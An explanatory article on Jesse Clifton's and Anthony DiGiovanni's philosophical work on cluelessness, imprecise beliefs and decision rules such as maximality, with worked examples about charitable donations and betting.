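# Jesse Clifton on cluelessness, unawareness and "Winning isn't enough"

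## Cluelessness, imprecise beliefs and Clifton's work on them

In philosophy, cluelessness means being unable to say whether one action's expected total consequences are better than, worse than or equal to another's. An action's expected consequences are the average of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability. The problem is most serious for the impartial altruist, someone who wants the best total consequences for everyone affected, wherever and whenever they live. Most of the people an action affects may not have been born yet, and nobody can foresee what it will do to them. James Lenman gave the problem its modern form in 2000, and the philosophers Hilary Greaves and Andreas Mogensen later restated it in terms of probability. Since 2024, Jesse Clifton has argued, alone and with colleagues, that we may have no idea whether our actions make the world better overall.

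Clifton came to the question from research on how advanced AI systems might fight or cooperate. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton 2020) set out an agenda for preventing conflict between such systems, and he is the third-named author of a later survey of the field, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues 2025). For about five years he led the Center on Long-Term Risk, which tries to reduce "s-risks", the risks of suffering on a cosmic scale. *Leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk* (Clifton, Cook and Taylor 2025) explains that he stepped down early in 2025 because he had come to think that nobody can tell whether work against s-risks lowers or raises expected suffering. The Center's other conceptual researchers had reached a similar view, but the rest of the staff and the board had not. He moved part-time to the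 funder Polaris Ventures to lead its grants for animal welfare, which he thought more promising, though he was not confident that this work avoided the problem of cluelessness either. The funder, now called Macroscopic Ventures, gave away around $30 million in 2025, according to its page on the EA Forum. By June 2026 Clifton was its Grants Director, according to *Announcing: Cluelessness Critiques Competition* (Tremlett and Aldred 2026), which also lists him as a judge of the competition, alongside Mogensen and Anthony DiGiovanni.

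*Winning isn't enough*, by Clifton and DiGiovanni (5 November 2024), argues that "good performance" gives very little guidance about which norms of rationality to follow. Clifton's *Reasons-based choice and cluelessness* (7 February 2025) tentatively suggests that an altruist could give zero net weight to conflicting reasons that nobody knows how to weigh. *Bracketing Cluelessness*, by Sylvester Kollin, Clifton, DiGiovanni and Nicolas Macé (8 September 2025), develops a formal theory in the same spirit, proposing that one choose on the basis of the effects one can compare. Clifton alone wrote the accompanying informal overview, dated 24 September.

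In the last piece, *Whose expected value?* (21 December 2025), also written alone, Clifton states a principle he calls Ideal Reflection. Under this principle, we should expect one action to do better than another if and only if we expect that an ideal reasoner would expect it to. This reasoner has exactly our evidence but can think through vastly more hypotheses. Clifton finds the principle plausible and thinks it gives a good argument for cluelessness, since most people who asked themselves what such a reasoner would conclude would end up far less sure of their own estimates. DiGiovanni developed in his own name the long argument from unawareness, meaning our failure to conceive of many of the possibilities that bear on a decision. The 2026 competition invited replies to that argument.

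### Simple and complex cluelessness

If you stop on the way home to help an old lady across the road, you both reach every later point of your journeys at a slightly different time. The two of you then delay or hurry other people by a few seconds, and some of them will conceive a child that day. A few seconds are enough to change which child they conceive, so everything that child does, and everything that follows from it, is partly a result of your stopping. Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, uses this example to argue against two comforting thoughts.

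One is that the effects of an action die away over time, but in fact the number of altered lives grows from one generation to the next. The other is that the good and bad effects cancel out, which Greaves answers with the theory of random walks. If each effect is equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, independently of the rest, the typical distance of the sum from zero grows with the square root of the number of effects. With a hundred times as many effects, the total is typically about ten times further from zero. So nobody can be much more than 50% confident that helping the old lady has better actual consequences than walking on.

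Decisions, however, rest on expected consequences. For any story in which helping the old lady across the road leads to an additional murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which walking past her does. If the two stories deserve equal probability, they cancel out when we compare the expected value of the two actions, leaving only the foreseeable benefit of getting her across the road. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it is harmless.

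Lenman had already objected to this kind of reasoning because it relies on a principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to possibilities when we have no more reason to believe one than another. That principle contradicts itself if we apply it without limits. If a book's cover is a single unknown colour, the chance that it is red is one half when the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but 1/*n* when they are the *n* colours on some list. Greaves replies that the paradox refutes only the unrestricted principle. She argues that some narrower version must be right, since the statistics of medical trials depend on one. She admits that nobody yet knows how to formulate it for most cases of interest, so her verdict on the old lady rests on the symmetry looking obvious, which it does.

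Complex cluelessness arises where that symmetry is missing. Greaves gives it three conditions: we have some reasons to think that one action's unforeseeable consequences would tend to be substantially better than another's, we have some reasons to think the reverse, and it is unclear how to weigh the two sets of reasons against each other. Her main example is the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes insecticide-treated bednets. Charity evaluators rank it highly by counting the deaths of young children that the nets avert, and their calculations include little else. But a child's survival also changes the size of the population, which affects a great many other people.

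Even the direction of the change is in dispute. Mogensen (2019) reviews the evidence in *Maximal cluelessness*. Many studies find that parents respond to lower child mortality by having fewer children, enough to offset the lives saved, while others find that the drop in births offsets only some of them. If the population does grow, more people put more strain on the natural world, but larger populations have historically been associated with more technical innovation, and some philosophers hold that additional lives worth living are good in themselves. These considerations lack the symmetry of the two dictator stories. No plausible principle requires us to split our confidence evenly whenever the arguments on a question are inconclusive.

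Greaves is unsure how much this should worry anyone. Decisions about going to war, choosing a degree or having children have the same structure, with good reasons on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them. Most people make such decisions without feeling paralysed. She concludes that either altruists make too much of their unease, or it comes from something other than her three conditions.

### Imprecise beliefs and maximality

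Textbook decision theory cannot model complex cluelessness. It represents a person's beliefs by a single probability distribution, which gives each action one expected value, so any two actions can be ranked. Greaves therefore explores a richer model, which Mogensen and Clifton's group also use. In this model a person can have imprecise beliefs, represented by a set of probability distributions called the person's representor. Clifton uses himself as an example in *Reasons-based choice and cluelessness*. If pressed for the probability of an AI catastrophe, he might say "maybe 10-90%", though he thinks it more honest to point at a heap of considerations and shrug.

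With a representor in place, comparing two actions takes several calculations where one used to do. We work out the expected value of both actions under each distribution in the set. Kollin and colleagues then define the possible results as follows:

- *A* is better than *B* if its expected value is at least as high under every distribution and higher under at least one.
- *A* and *B* are equally good if their expected values are the same under every distribution.
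- *A* and *B* are incomparable if some distributions favour *A* and others favour *B*.

Incomparability is the formal counterpart of cluelessness. A rule for choosing still has to be added, and the usual one is maximality: an action is permissible unless some alternative is better by the lights of the whole representor. When the representor contains a single distribution, maximality reduces to the familiar instruction to maximise expected value. (Mogensen's version is slightly stricter about what counts as better, asking for a higher expected value under every distribution. The two versions differ only where actions tie under some of the distributions.)

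### The donation case

Mogensen's own example is a choice between the malaria charity and the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to critically ill children. The malaria charity is clearly better on direct effects. A wish costs about $7,500 on average. In the figures Mogensen cites, the charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that an outcome as good as averting a young child's death costs between $757 and $3,197, so the money for one wish could pay for between two and ten such outcomes.

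Kollin and colleagues put numbers on the example, using arbitrary units of value. The malaria donation benefits one child, the wish donation benefits another, and both may affect whether humanity depletes its resources, which matters a great deal to future people.

| | Child at risk of malaria | Critically ill child | Future people, if resources are depleted | Future people, if not | Chance of depletion |
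|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria charity | 10 | 0 | −100 | 50 | 0.3 to 0.8 |
| Wish charity | 0 | 1 | −100 | 50 | 0.3 |

The wish donation has an expected value of 1 + 0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 50 = 6 under every distribution, because its chance of depletion is always 0.3. If *p* is the malaria donation's chance of depletion, its expected value is 10 − 100*p* + 50(1 − *p*), or 60 − 150*p*. This is 15 at *p* = 0.3 and −60 at *p* = 0.8. The malaria donation has the higher expected value only where 60 − 150*p* is greater than 6, so *p* must be below 0.36. Counting only the effects on the two children, the malaria donation is better by 9 units. Each extra percentage point of depletion risk lowers its expected value by 1.5, so a risk six points higher than the wish donation's cancels that advantage.

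Some distributions in the representor put *p* below 0.36 and others put it above. The two donations are therefore incomparable, and maximality permits both.

Being incomparable is different from being equally good. Suppose the nets became slightly more effective, and the benefit to the first child rose from 10 to 11. If the two donations had been exactly tied, this improvement would have made the malaria charity better. Here it only moves the charity's range to between −59 and 16, which still includes 6, so the donations remain incomparable. Greaves, who calls maximality the "liberal criterion", doubts that it captures what is uncomfortable about such choices, because it permits both options just as it would for two identical bales of hay, a choice nobody agonises over. She finds more promise in a rule on which it is indeterminate whether either option is permitted.

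Kollin and colleagues say that neither donation in the example is at least as good as the other for future people alone, but their numbers do not quite support this. For future people, the wish donation has an expected value of 5 and the malaria donation ranges from −70 to 5, so the malaria donation is never better and almost always worse. Letting the chance of depletion start at 0.2 instead of 0.3 fixes the problem. The malaria donation then ranges from −70 to 20 for future people and from −60 to 30 overall. Maximality still permits both donations, but the correction matters for bracketing, which involves considering groups of beneficiaries separately.

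### Mogensen's conclusion

Mogensen argues that when real donors choose between charities, long-run effects make up nearly all of the difference in expected value, and very small probabilities can change which charity comes out ahead. He cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that lowering the risk of human extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives, if we value outcomes by total welfare. Saving children from malaria presumably changes that risk a little, through population, growth and technology, but nobody knows in which direction. So some distributions in a reasonable representor will favour the wish charity, and an impartial altruist who has such beliefs and follows maximality need not prefer either charity to the other. Mogensen expects the same to be true of the other charities that GiveWell ranks highest.

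The conclusion depends on maximality, and Mogensen acknowledges that this rule has faults. With three or more options, it can permit an action that is not best under any distribution. It can also permit someone to refuse a guaranteed gain. Suppose your probability for a proposition ranges from 0.1 to 0.9, and you are offered two bets, one after the other. The first pays $15 if the proposition is false and loses $10 if it is true; the second does the opposite. Accepting both guarantees a gain of $5, but the expected value of each bet ranges from −$7.50 to $12.50, so maximality permits refusing the first and then the second. Mogensen finds that rival rules have problems too. One of them ranks actions by their lowest expected value anywhere in the representor, which he thinks is far too pessimistic to be a requirement of rationality. He claims only that we cannot rule maximality out, and so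 should not draw conclusions that are inconsistent with it.

The argument also depends on how widely the beliefs are spread. Mogensen says he cannot prove that a rational person's representor must be wide enough to include distributions that favour the wish charity, because there is no worked-out theory of how imprecise beliefs should respond to evidence. He relies here largely on an intuition that he considers forceful and widely shared enough to put the burden of proof on those who deny it.

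## The argument of "Winning isn't enough"

Clifton and DiGiovanni argue that no neutral standard of "winning" can by itself tell us which norms of belief and decision to follow. Each standard they examine either permits a very wide range of beliefs and decisions or, without further assumptions, measures something other than what we ultimately care about. This is their answer to critics of imprecise beliefs, who often object that people who hold them make worse decisions than ordinary Bayesians, who use a single probability distribution and update it on the evidence. Clifton and DiGiovanni reply that this objection assumes a neutral standard of winning that doesn't exist. They turn to cluelessness about the long run only at the end, where they derive it with the help of other premises.

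Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle about rational choice, shows the difficulty. A very reliable predictor has put $1 million in a closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to also take an open box containing $1,000. People who take only the closed box usually leave with $1 million, while people who take both usually leave with $1,000. Yet once the boxes are filled, taking both gets you $1,000 more than taking only the closed one, whatever the closed box contains. To say who is winning, we have to decide whether to compare the two kinds of people or the two options open to someone whose boxes are already filled, and rival decision theories disagree about which comparison is right.

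One reader complained under the post that nobody thinks a rule against bad strategies is enough to settle what to do, and that Clifton and DiGiovanni had quoted no one who does. Clifton replied that they had only described a common way of arguing for norms of rationality, but conceded they should have included citations. The complaint barely weakens the paper's argument, because the thesis is about what such arguments can establish, and people do use them against imprecise beliefs.

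### Avoiding dominated strategies

Clifton and DiGiovanni call a principle pragmatic if its standard for ways of forming beliefs or making decisions is whether they "perform well" in some sense. The most familiar such principle is to avoid dominated strategies, which they define loosely as courses of action certain to turn out worse than an available alternative. Nobody disputes this principle, so the question is how much follows from it.

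Three kinds of argument are offered for Bayesianism. Dutch book arguments show that incoherent probabilities can lead to a guaranteed loss. If you think rain is 60% likely and no rain is also 60% likely, you will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and 60 cents for one worth $1 if it doesn't, and lose 20 cents either way. Representation theorems show that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms behaves as if they were maximising expected utility under some probability distribution. Complete class theorems show that, under certain conditions, any strategy that isn't dominated is the best one for some prior, which is a probability distribution held before seeing the evidence.

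These results are all about behaviour. If nobody could model your choices as those of a Bayesian with some prior and utility function, you are disposed to play a dominated strategy. It doesn't follow that you must write down probabilities and calculate with them, or that you should have any particular prior. The prior that fits your choices after the fact might have nothing to do with what you believe.

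So a person with imprecise beliefs can pass the test too. Clifton and DiGiovanni's example is Dynamic Strong Maximality, a rule Sami Petersen proposed in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. It adapts a rule from Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). Bradley's rule first eliminates every option you like less than some other option, then any remaining option you consider exactly as good as an eliminated one. Petersen applies this to whole plans, which specify what you will do at each later choice. At every step you keep the plans that are acceptable now, except those that another plan beat at an earlier step.

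In Mogensen's two-bet example, the rule forbids refusing both bets, because accepting both guarantees a gain and is therefore better under every distribution. Accepting only one is permissible, since some distributions favour that over accepting both. Someone who has refused the first bet must therefore accept the second, even though either choice would be permissible if the second bet were offered alone.

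Petersen proves that agents who follow the rule never accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain. The proofs assume that the agent has precise beliefs and that the gaps in its preferences come from something else, so Clifton and DiGiovanni are applying them slightly beyond the case they cover. But the proofs aren't needed for someone who picks a plan at the outset and sticks to it. If the plan were certain to turn out worse than another, it would be worse under every distribution in the representor, and maximality would already have excluded it.

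Rather than sticking to a plan, someone could work out afresh at each step which plans are undominated and pick one of those. A commenter asked whether such a person would be dynamically inconsistent, meaning that they would make a series of choices they would have rejected as a whole at the start. DiGiovanni conceded that they probably would. His remedy is to also rule out, among the options that survive maximality now, any that were worse than some alternative according to your earlier representor. This filter is close to the second half of Petersen's rule, which DiGiovanni and Clifton had left out of their one-line summary, so the concession does little to weaken their position. DiGiovanni adds that the filter matters only if you care about consistency over time. Some philosophers don't: Brian Hedden argues that what is rational for you now doesn't depend on sparing your earlier self a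 loss.

Adam Elga had used the same pair of bets in 2010 to argue that rational beliefs must be precise. Suppose you give the proposition a single probability *p*. The first bet is then worth 15 − 25*p*, which is positive if *p* is below 0.6, and the second is worth 25*p* − 10, which is positive if *p* is above 0.4. Whatever *p* is, you will want at least one bet. Elga thinks any perfectly rational agent would accept at least one, and that no promising theory of imprecise beliefs can explain why.

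Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, finds gaps in both claims. Elga works through only one rule for imprecise beliefs, a fairly permissive one. He also values each bet as if the other did not exist, although the agent knows from the start that both are coming. Elga admits to having "no additional arguments" for why refusing both bets is irrational, and asks readers to imagine a person who does it. Chandler proves that at least one well-known imprecise theory satisfies a slightly weaker version of Elga's principle, though the most permissive theories violate even that.

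A simpler reply is to accept Elga's verdict about the bets and use Dynamic Strong Maximality to derive it from imprecise beliefs plus planning. Oddly, though, whether you may refuse the second bet then depends on whether you took the first, even though the first bet is over and does not affect what the second one pays.

### A plan that beats saying nothing

Once the rule applies to plans, it may forbid more than Clifton and DiGiovanni suggest. A commenter named Lukas gave an example. A friend plans to donate $1,000 to AI alignment research and asks for your advice. Your friend will give $2,000 if you say the donation is a good idea, nothing if you say it's a bad idea, and $1,000 if you stay silent. You could first do some research, which has a 50% chance of making the donation look very slightly better to you and a 50% chance of making it look very slightly worse. Either way, you will still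 be clueless about whether alignment donations do more good than harm.

Suppose the expected value of each $1,000 ranges from −100 to 100 (in arbitrary units) across your representor, and the research will move it up or down by 1. Ignoring any effects of doing the research, the options compare as follows.

| What you do | Expected donation | Value under the most pessimistic distribution | Value under the most optimistic distribution |
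|---|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | $1,000 | −100 | 100 |
| Recommend it regardless | $2,000 | −200 | 200 |
| Advise against it regardless | $0 | 0 | 0 |
| Follow the research | $1,000 | −99 | 101 |

Following the research is better than silence by 1 unit under every distribution. It leaves the expected donation unchanged but moves $1,000 from the case where you found a reason against donating to the case where you found a reason in favour. Silence is therefore impermissible, while the other three plans remain incomparable with one another. Lukas concluded that if you are clueless because you can't weigh many considerations on both sides, it may still be wrong never to try to influence the long run. He did not think the argument would work if you couldn't tell which side a given consideration was on.

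The example is sensitive to small changes in the chance of a favourable finding. If that chance were 51%, following the research would raise the expected donation to $1,020. Under the most pessimistic distribution, the plan's value would then be 1.02 × (−99), or about −101, which is worse than silence. With a known chance of 51%, you could adjust the amounts to compensate. But if all you can say is that the chance lies between 49% and 51%, no adjustment works for the whole range, and with these numbers the plan and silence become incomparable again.

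DiGiovanni's own reply concerned the side effects of research. He granted that doing the research and following it is better than doing it and staying silent, but argued that this doesn't settle whether to do the research at all. Doing research instead of a project with near-term benefits has messy consequences, which make you clueless again. Getting the information without doing the research doesn't help much either. Your friend's extra donation will have many effects besides more alignment research, so you would need evidence about all of them taken together. Lukas agreed that side effects could change the result and was unsure how to analyse them.

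Later a commenter called vivek s tried to remove the side effects by supposing that the research takes only five seconds, enough to look up the verdict of a new report, and that any knock-on effects cancel out, as in Greaves's simple cluelessness. Then following the report is better than doing nothing. vivek s thought this contradicted the claim that the options are incomparable, but withdrew the objection when DiGiovanni pointed out that only the unconditional recommendations are incomparable. The modified example still stands, though. DiGiovanni's reply is about how often such cases arise in practice, and he said he hadn't meant it as a defence of incomparability in principle.

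Lukas also asked about a person's whole policy, including how they would respond to everything they might learn. Someone who works on animal welfare because they are clueless about the long run might change their plans drastically after learning a detail about how shrimp are slaughtered, but not at all after learning something that seems highly relevant to the far future. To avoid dominated strategies, they must act as if they held precise beliefs under which this whole policy is best for total welfare. Lukas doubted that any reasonable beliefs would make this policy best, and proposed that the precise beliefs a person acts as if they held should at least belong to their representor.

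DiGiovanni rejects that requirement because he regards the prior that fits your behaviour as a mathematical device, not a belief. Suppose each of your distributions gives some claim a probability either between 0.2 and 0.49 or between 0.51 and 0.7. Maximality then lets you bet as if the probability were 0.5, although none of your distributions gives that number. Similarly, you could act as if helping shrimp had almost no long-run effect even if, on every distribution you take seriously, the effect is very good or very bad. The reply is consistent, but it means acting on a view of the future that you would not accept as a reasonable belief.

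### Long-run success and track records

Perhaps this is too much to ask of human beings, who can't carry out Bayesian calculations and have to rely on rules of thumb. We could then call a rule of thumb good if its results approach the best possible ones as experience accumulates. Computer scientists have proved many theorems showing that particular rules do this. In a "multi-armed bandit" problem, for example, a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts, and a strategy is good if its average shortfall against the best machine shrinks towards zero.

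Clifton and DiGiovanni give two reasons why such results don't help an altruist concerned with the long run. The gambler sees what each machine pays, whereas we never directly observe the outcomes we care about, such as whether a particular safety measure prevented an AI catastrophe. We see only proxies, and we need further assumptions to infer the outcomes from them. The theorems also assume that we can always try again after a mistake, but some events would lock in their consequences permanently.

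A more modest standard is past success, which Gregory Lewis uses to defend precise probabilities in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*. In December 2017, a public forecasting site asked whether another EU member state would schedule a referendum on leaving the EU or the eurozone before 2019. Lewis knew almost nothing about the politics of the 27 countries involved, but he put the chance at 10%, and no referendum was scheduled. Someone with equally little knowledge but imprecise beliefs might have included a distribution that put the chance above 50%. They could not then have said that betting against a referendum at even odds was better than not betting, so they would have passed up a profitable bet.

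Lewis knows that one success proves little, so he gives his average Brier score, a common measure of squared error in forecasts on which 0 is perfect and always answering 50% earns 0.5. He averaged about 0.23 over many questions, most of them on subjects he knew little about, while the median forecaster on the same questions scored about 0.32. He anticipates the objection that these questions come with base rates, while nobody has a base rate for the long-run effects of saving a child. He replies that base rates aren't always enough in ordinary forecasting either. If the press reports that the president is unhappy with his chief of staff, you can't work out from staff turnover rates how far to raise the chance of a dismissal. In both domains we follow several interacting chains of uncertain inference, and we may have missed something more important than anything we thought of. Since precise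 guesses beat chance in ordinary forecasting, Lewis thinks we should expect our guesses about long-run effects to be "better than nothing".

Clifton and DiGiovanni reply that a good record is evidence about a new problem only if similar mechanisms are at work there. Gut feeling works well for judging people but badly for picking stocks, as we would expect from what we know about psychology. Even a forecaster who just looks up how often similar things have happened must decide which things count as similar. Our beliefs about the relevant mechanisms also need support. If their only support were the past success of our way of forming beliefs, we would have to ask why that success should carry over, and the same question would arise for each further answer.

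This is a weaker refutation than it may appear, because Lewis gives a reason to expect success to carry over, which is that the two kinds of problem are hard in the same ways. But even if they are, what makes people good at solving one kind may not help them with the other. Lewis says his 10% came mostly from a base rate. Knowing that political upheavals are rare helps with a question about referendums, but it doesn't help us judge whether a larger population would be good for the far future. Nobody has ever received a score for a forecast of that kind.

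The record also doesn't show that beliefs should be perfectly precise. Someone whose probability for a referendum ranged from 5% to 20% would have taken the even-odds bet too. In *Should you go with your best guess?*, a January 2025 follow-up, DiGiovanni argues more generally that the success of geopolitical forecasters leaves open how precise our beliefs should be, especially in unfamiliar domains. We also can't settle the question by testing different kinds of belief on toy problems. We would have to decide how much weight to give each problem as a guide to the real ones, and that requires the very beliefs we were trying to choose.

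### Intuitions about what to do

Some people reject a theory because of what it recommends. They think, for example, that a way of reasoning must be wrong if it implies that you have no idea whether trying to do good does any good. Clifton and DiGiovanni find this hard to reconcile with judging actions by their consequences. In their view, intuitions about which actions lead to good results can guide us, but treating a recommendation as correct in its own right, whatever its results, "looks like a rejection of consequentialism".

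In the comments, DiGiovanni quoted Lewis as an example. Lewis had been discussing belief inertia. If your representor contains every possible bias of a coin, no number of flips will narrow the range, because the set always includes some distribution that the evidence barely changes. Lewis worries that a few distributions of this kind could make longtermist altruism "a fool's errand". He thinks it isn't one, and that if it is, this isn't the reason. Part of his complaint is that evidence can't change such beliefs, which would be a defect whatever they implied about altruism. DiGiovanni does not defend beliefs that wide, and thinks the range should narrow as evidence accumulates.

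This part of the case is weaker than the rest. Philosophers routinely give up a principle because it has an implausible implication. A consequentialist can do this too, since they may just be more confident in the verdict than in the principle about belief that implies the opposite. DiGiovanni answers that we can only rely on intuition when choosing basic principles of reasoning, whereas an intuition about the far future deserves weight only if we have reason to think it is reliable. This helps against someone who just feels sure that their work improves the far future, but it is less clear that it helps against someone who finds the principle itself less credible after seeing what it implies.

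### Non-pragmatic principles

If performance can't select our norms, something else has to. Clifton and DiGiovanni turn to non-pragmatic principles, which we accept because they are compelling on reflection. They list six:

- **Indifference:** without any information, give equal weight to symmetrical possibilities, such as the faces of a die.
- **Occam's razor:** give less weight to hypotheses that posit more fundamental entities or more complex laws.
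- **Fit with the evidence:** give more weight to hypotheses that make our observations more probable.
- **Deference:** adopt the beliefs of someone who knows much more about a question and reasons at least as well.
- **Imprecision:** where the evidence and the other norms don't settle on a precise probability, have imprecise beliefs.
- **Regularity:** don't give a logically possible proposition a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

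Occam's razor is an example of a principle we can't justify by its past performance alone. The hypothesis that it works until today and then stops fits our experience as well as the hypothesis that it will keep working. Our main reason for dismissing the first hypothesis is that it is more complicated, and that reason already assumes Occam's razor.

The argument doesn't rule out ordinary Bayesianism. Someone who finds the axioms of precise probability compelling can use Occam's razor to choose a prior, update it by how well hypotheses fit the evidence and, with a few more principles, maximise expected utility. But they can't claim that this approach wins by a standard their opponents already accept. Clifton and DiGiovanni don't insist that there is a fact about which principles are correct. They compare the choice to ethics, where people who doubt that there are moral facts can still reflect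 on what they find most compelling.

Since people rarely reason with explicit probabilities, the principles also have looser versions. Under the loose version of imprecision, Clifton and DiGiovanni would treat it as indeterminate which of two actions is better when many considerations point in different directions, there is no clear way to weigh them, and simple models give different answers after small and seemingly arbitrary changes. They favour suspending judgment wherever the other norms don't settle the question, and they expect this to happen often with the long-run effects of our actions.

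Lewis thinks the norms leave open what to believe less often than that. He might allow that the chance of rain tomorrow could be 5% or 70%, but he would still find one figure more reasonable than the other. He thinks we do better to combine such impressions into a single distribution than to give up a comparison whenever one distribution in the representor disagrees with the rest. The dispute is therefore about whether these faint leanings are evidence that should count for something or arbitrary choices we should decline to make. In "Winning isn't enough", Clifton and DiGiovanni state their preference for suspending judgment without arguing for it at length. They conclude only that, on the most plausible decision rules for such beliefs, an impartial altruist "might well" be clueless about what to do.

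## Unawareness and the challenge to longtermist priorities

"Winning isn't enough" doesn't settle how imprecise our beliefs about the far future should be. DiGiovanni took up that question in 2025 in a series of posts under his own name. He concluded that they should be imprecise enough to leave an impartial altruist with no justified preference between any two actions. His main reason is unawareness, which for him also covers possibilities that we understand only in outline. In June 2026 he condensed the series into a summary that shares the title *Cluelessness* with Greaves's paper. The argument has three premises:

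1. To be justified in preferring one action to another on impartial grounds, you must "expect" that an idealised version of yourself, able to add up all the possible consequences, would give it the higher expected value. It isn't enough that the action looks good by some rule of thumb.
2. If your grasp of the possible consequences is coarse enough, you have no grounds for expecting this idealised self to rank either action higher, or to rank them equal. You should then neither give each action a single expected value nor force yourself to make a "best guess" about which is better.
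3. Because of unawareness, our grasp of the consequences of any two actions is in fact that coarse.

The conclusion is that nobody is justified in preferring any action to any other on impartial grounds. When a reader asked whether we are always in this position, DiGiovanni answered that we probably are at present, though far more evidence and better models of the cosmos might change that. He doesn't infer that nothing matters, because reasons to be honest or compassionate, for example, don't depend on total consequences.

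The first premise resembles Clifton's principle of Ideal Reflection, which he arrived at through a puzzle about effective altruists. They often talk about "the" expected value of a project as if it were a fact one could estimate, but on the usual Bayesian view an expected value depends on whose beliefs we use. If we mean the beliefs of an ideal reasoner with our evidence, there is something to estimate. Clifton admits that it is hard to say who this reasoner is, because we would have to specify a process of reflection on questions such as how to choose a prior, and there probably isn't a single correct process. He thinks this could make our expectations even less determinate. It could also undermine the principle, because if the idea of an ideal reasoner makes no sense, we can't have expectations about what one would think.

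### Why a single number would be arbitrary

Even a possibility we have thought of may be too broad to evaluate. "Misaligned superintelligent AI takes over" covers a future in which the AI turns everything within reach into paperclips and another in which it leaves humans 1% of the reachable universe. In *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025), DiGiovanni imagines one probability distribution that gives these futures weights of 80% and 20%, and another that reverses them. If the first future were worth 0 and the second 100, the takeover's expected value would be 20 on the first distribution and 80 on the second. He then compares actions by maximality.

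Nothing in the evidence supports choosing 50 over 40 or 60. This is the arbitrariness argument for imprecise beliefs, and Kollin and colleagues also rely on it. They add that a set of distributions reflects the evidence better than a single one, since it can include every distribution consistent with the evidence, and there are many of these when the evidence is thin.

Defenders of precise probabilities sometimes reply that this is only discomfort with committing to a number. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, points out that you would name one if somebody held a gun to your head. DiGiovanni agrees, but argues that even then you would have no impartial reason to pick that number over many others. We could instead take a weighted average of the distributions, but then we would need precise weights. Kollin and colleagues think that demanding those, after granting that precise probabilities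 are arbitrary, "borders on incoherence".

The endpoints of a range are arbitrary too. DiGiovanni concedes this and says the ranges in his own worked example come "out of thin air", but he sees no sense in replacing them with an even more arbitrary single number. That is a fair reply to someone who wants a single number, but maximality still has a problem, because adding one distribution at the edge of the representor can turn a clear preference into incomparability.

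### The catchall

Decision theorists often represent everything we haven't thought of by a single proposition, the catchall. Philosophers of science assessing theories should similarly reserve some probability for theories nobody has invented yet, but Henderson and colleagues (2010), whom Kollin and colleagues cite, found no principled way to decide how much. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016) suggested giving the catchall no probability, not even an imprecise one. Kollin and colleagues think this goes too far and prefer to use a large set of probability distributions.

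The argument that two actions are incomparable also assumes that they affect the catchall's probability or value in ways we can't estimate. An unknown probability isn't enough, because if the catchall were equally likely and equally good whatever we did, it wouldn't change which action was better.

DiGiovanni argues for this from how we discover new possibilities, and credits Clifton with the key points. Suppose you campaign for the welfare of digital minds, and then realise that your campaign might help misaligned AIs take over by winning them human sympathy. To judge whether the possibilities you still haven't thought of are also worse than you expected, and by how much, you would need to know how likely you were to think of this risk if the rest of the catchall were mostly good, and how likely if it were mostly bad. Your ideas are also a biased sample, and nobody knows the net effect of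 the biases. A bias towards action may bring to mind reasons to intervene, an aversion to risk may bring to mind reasons not to, and much depends on what you happen to have read.

We could try to avoid a catchall by dividing the future into categories that cover every possibility. But the number of categories grows exponentially with the number of features we consider, and ten yes-or-no features give 1,024. Each category would still contain very different futures. For instance, we could know that AI sentience is hard to detect and that most people want to keep AIs under control, and still not know whether the campaign does more good than harm.

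### How imprecise Clifton thinks we should be

None of this requires total ignorance. Clifton writes in a comment that in most real cases our beliefs should be vague, but much less imprecise than a probability range from 0 to 1. Many probabilities may be defensible "as long as they're not super close to 1 or 0". He thinks it is reasonable, with such beliefs, to strictly prefer a bet if its payoff is extreme enough.

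His exception is a hypothetical case in which a demon tells you that the F of every X lies between 0 and 1, and asks how likely it is that the F of the next X is below ½. You have no idea what F and X mean. If you spread your probability evenly over the values of F, the answer is ½. If you spread it evenly over the values of F², the answer is ¼, because F is below ½ exactly when F² is below ¼. With other powers of F you can get any answer between 0 and 1, and you have no reason to think one scale is more natural than another.

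Clifton thinks maximally imprecise beliefs are sensible here, even though they leave it indeterminate whether to take a bet that pays 10¹⁰ if F is below ½. He admits this feels bad. But a precise prior also feels bad, because it would commit you to refusing other bets that look extremely good on different but equally arbitrary priors.

In another comment, Clifton says he can't think of a real process that calls for maximally imprecise beliefs, and that cluelessness about consequences doesn't require anything close to them. The donation case supports this, because the two donations would still be incomparable if the malaria donation's chance of depleting resources ranged only from 30% to 40%. Its expected value would then range from 15 down to 0, while the wish donation's would be 6.

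### Lock-in and backfire

Longtermists usually argue that the future is so vast that even a tiny chance of improving it outweighs any benefit we could provide today. If our beliefs are imprecise, this argument can leave us with no recommendation, because the stakes are just as vast under any probability distribution on which an action does harm.

Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill considered this problem in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021). They don't think any reasonable representor contains a probability function on which work on AI risk saves only 0.001 lives per $100 in expectation. That would be one life per $100,000, about thirty times the highest cost Mogensen cites for doing as much good as averting a child's death from malaria. They grant that this is less clear than the claim that such a function would be unreasonable as someone's only probability function. Kollin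 and colleagues call Greaves and MacAskill's confidence unjustified, given how little we know about the far future and our effects on it. DiGiovanni thinks the same passage greatly understates how often interventions might backfire.

Longtermists respond to the charge that the far future is unpredictable by arguing that some events could lock in their consequences, making what follows much easier to foresee. Human extinction would be bad, for example, and a benevolent superintelligence that guaranteed a flourishing civilisation would be good. Kollin and colleagues reply that we can know the value of such an event without knowing whether our actions make it more likely. They take three examples from Friederich's *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term* (2025). Cutting nuclear arsenals could weaken deterrence and make a first strike more likely. Research on new pathogens, meant to prevent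 pandemics, could help someone build a bioweapon. Even warning people about catastrophic risks could show malicious actors new ways to cause harm.

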